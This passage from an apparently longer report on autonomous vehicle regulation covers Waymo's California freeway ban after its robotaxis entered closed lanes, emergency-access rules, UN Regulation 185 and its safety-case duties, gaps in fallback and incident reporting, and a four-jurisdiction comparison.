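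The mileage requirement would probably not have exposed the fault that led cars to enter closed freeway lanes. Suppose Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, a tenth of them on freeways. Eleven entries in 40 days then come to about one per 200,000 freeway miles. Even if all 50,000 test miles were on freeways, the chance of seeing an entry would be only about one in five. Test miles can show that a car copes with ordinary traffic, but the company needs another way to find out how the car behaves at a closure, such as deliberately driving to known construction zones.

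The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain. This restriction is easier to enforce for a city boundary, which the car can check on a map, than for a condition the car has to recognise, because its software may fail to detect a closed lane. The rules partly address this by requiring the company to keep its maps up to date with road changes, using reliable public information where appropriate.

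Since 1 July 2026, companies running lighter Level 4 or 5 vehicles have also had to certify that emergency officials can reach them and control their cars:

- Staff who can see the car's situation answer a dedicated telephone line within 30 seconds, whenever a car is on a public road.
- An official standing near the car can reach such staff within 30 seconds through a voice device.
- Staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
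- Within two minutes of an official's message, the company instructs its fleet to leave or avoid an area, for as long as the official specifies.

The 30-second limit is a real change after the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and the cars may take longer to leave. The messages could help on freeways if police near a construction site sent one after the first wrong entry. Only emergency officials can send them, so a road crew would presumably have to go through those officials. At least one car will usually be in the closed lane by the time anyone sends a message.

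Since July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let police send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when they see its driverless car break a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket. A notice does not stop the car, but it gives the DMV evidence from outside the company. It covers only what an officer sees, which may be very little on a freeway at night.

### Waymo's answer

Waymo said that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also points to its record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times'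 *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data.

The record is good evidence about city streets, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it does not address the DMV's concern about workers on foot beside fast-moving cars. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. Even if the eleven autumn entries were independent, eleven without a collision are consistent with a crash risk of up to about 24% per entry. A car that enters a site at freeway speed could kill several people, so even a much smaller risk would be unacceptable.

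Waymo's better argument is that the ban also causes harm. Without freeways, some trips take longer and cost more, and the cars spend more time among pedestrians and cyclists. If 480,000 street miles replaced 400,000 freeway miles each week, Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would imply about one injury crash every three weeks, minus those that the freeway miles would have caused. The ban is still reasonable, because the harm it prevents is more severe and Waymo could not yet explain how it would keep its cars from entering closed lanes again, but the harm it causes matters more the longer it lasts.

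To return, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The conditions reported so far include no figure or deadline. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. At the rate assumed above, it would need about 600,000 freeway miles without a wrong entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars had improved. Fifty cars each driving 300 miles a day could cover that in 40 days, but most of those miles would pass no closure. A few thousand deliberate approaches to real and staged closures, with the cones in awkward places and a person ready to brake, would give the DMV much better evidence.

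## UN Regulation 185: the safety case becomes a legal duty

California's rules of April 2026 require a company to describe its safety case. On 24 June 2026 in Geneva, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments write common vehicle rules, went further. It adopted two texts that require a manufacturer to write a safety case for an automated driving system and submit it to a public authority for assessment.

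### Two texts with different legal force

UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Most of its members use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour, and 13 countries voted to add the same rules to the 1998 agreement.

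Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer with approval from one country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. This spares companies repeated assessments, but one lax authority could let vehicles with weak safety cases onto roads in dozens of countries. Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for approval authorities. In reply to a question from Switzerland, the UK's representative said these requirements do not apply to authorities that merely accept another country's approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

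The global regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. Each country in the 1998 agreement has to start putting all or part of it into national law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. A country that decides it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason. The United States could therefore vote for the regulation without adopting any of it.

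In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. This wait is longer than the roughly one month reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

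The forum's experts kept amending both texts until June. The quotations below come from the draft global regulation that NHTSA opened for comment in January. Most of the later changes filled in numbers and cross-references, but some affected fallback and data recording.

### The competent and careful driver

The draft required a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to all drivers. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, the reduction relative to them would be 64%.

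The draft also required the system to obey traffic rules and stated that its driving "shall not cause collisions", so a good crash record alone would not be enough. A fleet that rarely crashes but drives past stopped school buses would not comply.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of automated vehicles, supported adoption of the global regulation but told NHTSA that these requirements were too absolute for US law. Sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably, and cars need distance to stop. Causing a collision is narrower than being involved in one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an attempt to define the difference in formulas, but the draft contained no such definition. The alliance also quoted NHTSA's 2025 admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards of this kind "do not yet exist".

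Consumer Reports agrees that the benchmark is too vague, but it wants NHTSA to add objective criteria, while the alliance wants regulators to rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk. That standard is no easier to measure, but it benefits US manufacturers because NHTSA mostly decides what is unreasonable after the vehicles are on the road.

### What the authority examines

The rules require a safety management system for the company and a safety case for the particular automated feature. The management system sets out who is accountable for safety, how the company controls risks and what it requires of its suppliers. An authority audits this system. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan in 2018, so it would have failed such an audit. The alliance complained that the draft did not specify the auditors' qualifications, how often they should repeat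 the audit, or whether one country's audit would count in another.

A safety case under the draft had three parts:

- a description of the system and its operational design domain;
- a safety concept, which explains how the design deals with hazards;
- an argument made up of claims, reasoning and evidence.

The argument has the same structure as a UL 4600 safety case, but a manufacturer cannot omit it or withhold it from the authority. The draft also required an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The alliance wants to allow internal reviewers, as UL 4600 does, partly because there may not be enough qualified outsiders.

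The manufacturer has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft did not specify how many would be enough. The alliance warned that this would create "an infinite test space". The complaint is fair, though any fixed number would be arbitrary, and a safety case is supposed to explain why the situations tested are enough.

Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run far more encounters than a track, so the manufacturer has to show that the simulator's results are credible. Suppose a simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 24 metres, but the real car needs 27 metres on the track. If the simulated car stopped with less than three metres to spare in 300 of 10,000 encounters, the simulator could have missed up to 300 collisions. The draft's simulation requirements also covered the qualifications of the people running the simulator. The alliance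 thinks assessors should concentrate on the credibility of the results, and here it has a point, because comparing the results with track tests checks the simulator directly.

The authority then assesses the safety case and may run its own confirmatory tests. Some rules may be hard to assess. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa.

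### Reports from the road

Manufacturers also have duties after release. The draft required prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events and periodic reports on trends. The car must have a data recorder.

The alliance objected that the thresholds were too low. An injury counted if it needed "medical attention", which could include a visit to a pharmacy for a bandage. Damage counted if a car had to be towed, even if a minor impact had broken only a sensor. The alliance prefers the current US rule, under which NHTSA requires reports within five days for crashes that meet set criteria and monthly reports for other crashes of automated vehicles.

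A towing threshold can still reveal serious faults. Nobody was hurt in the low-speed Austin crash that probably led to Waymo's recall over police hand signals, but both vehicles needed towing.

Consumer Reports wants more detail than either system provides. It asked NHTSA to require companies to report whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether it had requested a takeover or begun a fallback, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven. A regulator cannot calculate a crash rate without the mileage, a problem IIHS ran into with companies other than Waymo.

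### When the car cannot continue

The rules distinguish features that rely on a person as a fallback (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). These categories roughly match SAE Levels 3 and 4.

| | With a fallback user (ADSF-1) | Without a fallback user (ADSF-2) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's part | Stays awake and correctly seated, while the system keeps checking | None, though there may be people in the car |
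| When the system cannot continue | Asks the user to take over, and falls back to a mitigated risk condition if the handover fails | Falls back to a mitigated risk condition by itself |
| Where it stops | Aims for a safe place that complies with traffic rules | Aims for a safe place that complies with traffic rules |

The last row was in dispute. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify MRC for ADSF-2* (2026), SAE asked the experts in April to correct draft guidance that let features without a fallback user meet a lower standard when they stopped. That would make little sense, since these features have nobody else to rely on. At about the same time, the experts working on Regulation 185 recommended dropping an explanation of how the two kinds of feature differ in fallback. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026) explains that they had not fully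 explored the differences.

The handover also has weak points, and in September and October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed corrections. The adopted rules treat touching the steering wheel and looking towards the road as signs of engagement. The proposals would require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to respond appropriately to the transfer, and would let the user look at several relevant areas instead of one. They would also have the system reduce its control gradually, and take control back if the user drives unsafely. Under Regulation 157, too, a driver can end the ten-second handover before understanding the traffic.

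Braking limits are less clear. Regulation 157 sets a target of no more than 4 metres per second squared for the stop that follows an ignored request. The global regulation uses the same figure as a threshold, in an annex that describes traffic situations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* shows that the experts confirmed it in May, in a table that also mentions the fallback to a mitigated risk condition. The threshold may therefore define a test situation, and it would be wrong to read it as a limit on braking in every fallback. Under such a limit, a car would need 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h.

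The draft required the car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". A Cruise car that followed this rule would not have dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, and the emergency crew could still have decided when to move the car off her leg. The alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A more serious objection is that the rule would be dangerous on a level crossing, where the car may need to move at once.

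In another paper for the October 2026 session, the UK suggested considering new requirements for how a system performs when the remote support it expects does not arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

### Unsafe stops that nobody has to report

In April 2026 SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026). Manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not a car that reached that condition in an unsafe place (a term the text did not define) or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

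The adopted regulation probably still has this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) lists the changes in the final version of Regulation 185, and none of them concerns the reporting of unsafe stops. The summary may omit a small change, but a later paper also suggests that the gap remains. In September, three months after the vote, the UK still listed the definition of a mitigated risk condition, and a manufacturer's duties after a vehicle reaches one, as open questions.

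The gap matters because stops in dangerous places are much more common than the crashes they cause. Suppose a fleet stops in a live lane of a fast road 50 times a month, and one such stop in 500 leads to a crash. On average, the authority would receive its first crash report after ten months and about 500 dangerous stops. The periodic reports might mention the stops earlier, but only if the manufacturer had decided to count them.

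The experts could close the gap by listing the most important places, such as railway tracks, tunnels, junctions and live lanes of fast roads, and requiring manufacturers to report every stop there. California already requires this for cars stranded on rail tracks.

General warning indicators would not replace such a list. The European Commission told the October session about research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large driving study. The best indicator, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This could help an authority compare two software releases, but it could miss a car stranded on a level crossing, which may have no vehicle ahead of it.

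### An argument or a test

Japan's co-chair of the expert group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told AFP after the vote that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". He was responding to the suspicion that negotiators had weakened the rules to bring in all the large car markets.

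A safety argument has an advantage over a test because no list of tests can cover everything a driverless car will meet, and a manufacturer can adjust its software to pass tests it knows in advance. The danger in relying on the argument is that the manufacturer also writes it, and knows better than anyone where its evidence is weak.

Confirmatory tests reduce this danger, though not for rare faults. Suppose an authority stages 30 lane closures. If the car wrongly enters one closure in ten, the authority has a 96% chance of seeing it fail at least once. If the car wrongly enters one in 200, the chance is only 14%, yet a fleet that encountered 1,000 closures a week would wrongly enter about five of them. For faults this rare, the authority depends on the manufacturer's evidence and on reports from the road.

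The alliance accepts the safety case as a way to show that a system is free from unreasonable risk. It opposes having an authority approve the case before release, arguing that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth and that long reviews would delay safer vehicles. It wants NHTSA to audit the documents and concentrate on monitoring after release. But an agency without the engineers to find a flaw before release would also struggle to find it in an audit, when the cars would already be carrying passengers.

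The alliance's objection about lawsuits is more convincing. In the United States, people suing a manufacturer can demand its internal documents. An honest safety case records the remaining doubts, which a plaintiff's lawyer could use against the company, so manufacturers may write down fewer of them. Legal protection for internal safety analyses would encourage candour, but it would also keep evidence from injured people. A narrower protection could let lawyers see a recorded doubt but stop them from presenting it as an admission of fault.

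Consumer Reports thinks a safety case should supplement enforceable standards, never replace them. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. The AAMVA (2026), the association of US state motor vehicle administrators, also favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

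A few compulsory tests would complement the safety case. An authority could easily test whether a car stops for a school bus, detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at a set distance, or stays still after hitting a dummy. Passing would not prove that the car was safe, but a car that failed could not go on the road, even if its safety case was persuasive.

### Four jurisdictions

| | Main rule | Status in late 2026 |
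|---|---|---|
| European Union | Type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but not yet fully in effect |
| China | Mandatory national standard GB 44721:2026 | Published on 30 July 2026; applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |
| United States | Voluntary federal guidance | Open for comment until 31 July 2027 |

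The EU already had its own approval rule. In March 2026, without waiting for Regulation 185, the European Commission (2026) added technical specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

The UK's Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers", almost the same benchmark as the UN rules. In June 2025 the government set a target of bringing the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. The UK is a party to the 1958 agreement, so Regulation 185 should apply there from January unless the UK objects or opts out.

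China helped to write the UN rules and is making its own more specific. The industry ministry said that the national standard would build on the global regulation with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, and would strengthen user training to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs notes in its summary of the standard that if the user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes as part of its stop. This requirement is easier to check than the UN's aim of reaching a safe place, but it leaves less room for other designs that might be just as safe.

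No US federal rule requires a safety case. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and to concern the vehicle's performance, and the alliance argues that a rule requiring manufacturers to write documents cannot meet those requirements. The alliance suggests a separate regulation, like the ones NHTSA uses for reporting and record-keeping. NHTSA has so far chosen guidance, which manufacturers do not have to follow. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on topics including safety cases, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash. It plans to release drafts chapter by chapter, and may extend the comment period beyond July 2027.

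A bill in Congress would go further by requiring safety cases for driverless trucks. Regulation 185 covers trucks and buses as well as cars, so countries that apply it will not need a separate law for trucks.

Any federal rule would also raise the question of what states could still regulate. Consumer Reports wants federal reporting requirements to be a minimum that states can add to. In its 2024 survey, 52% of adults thought local government should keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles may use its roads, and 21% disagreed. The alliance, which complains that rules differ across states, wants NHTSA to analyse how a federal framework would affect existing state regulations. If such a framework had overridden California's permit system, the DMV might have been unable to order Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways two days after they entered closed lanes.
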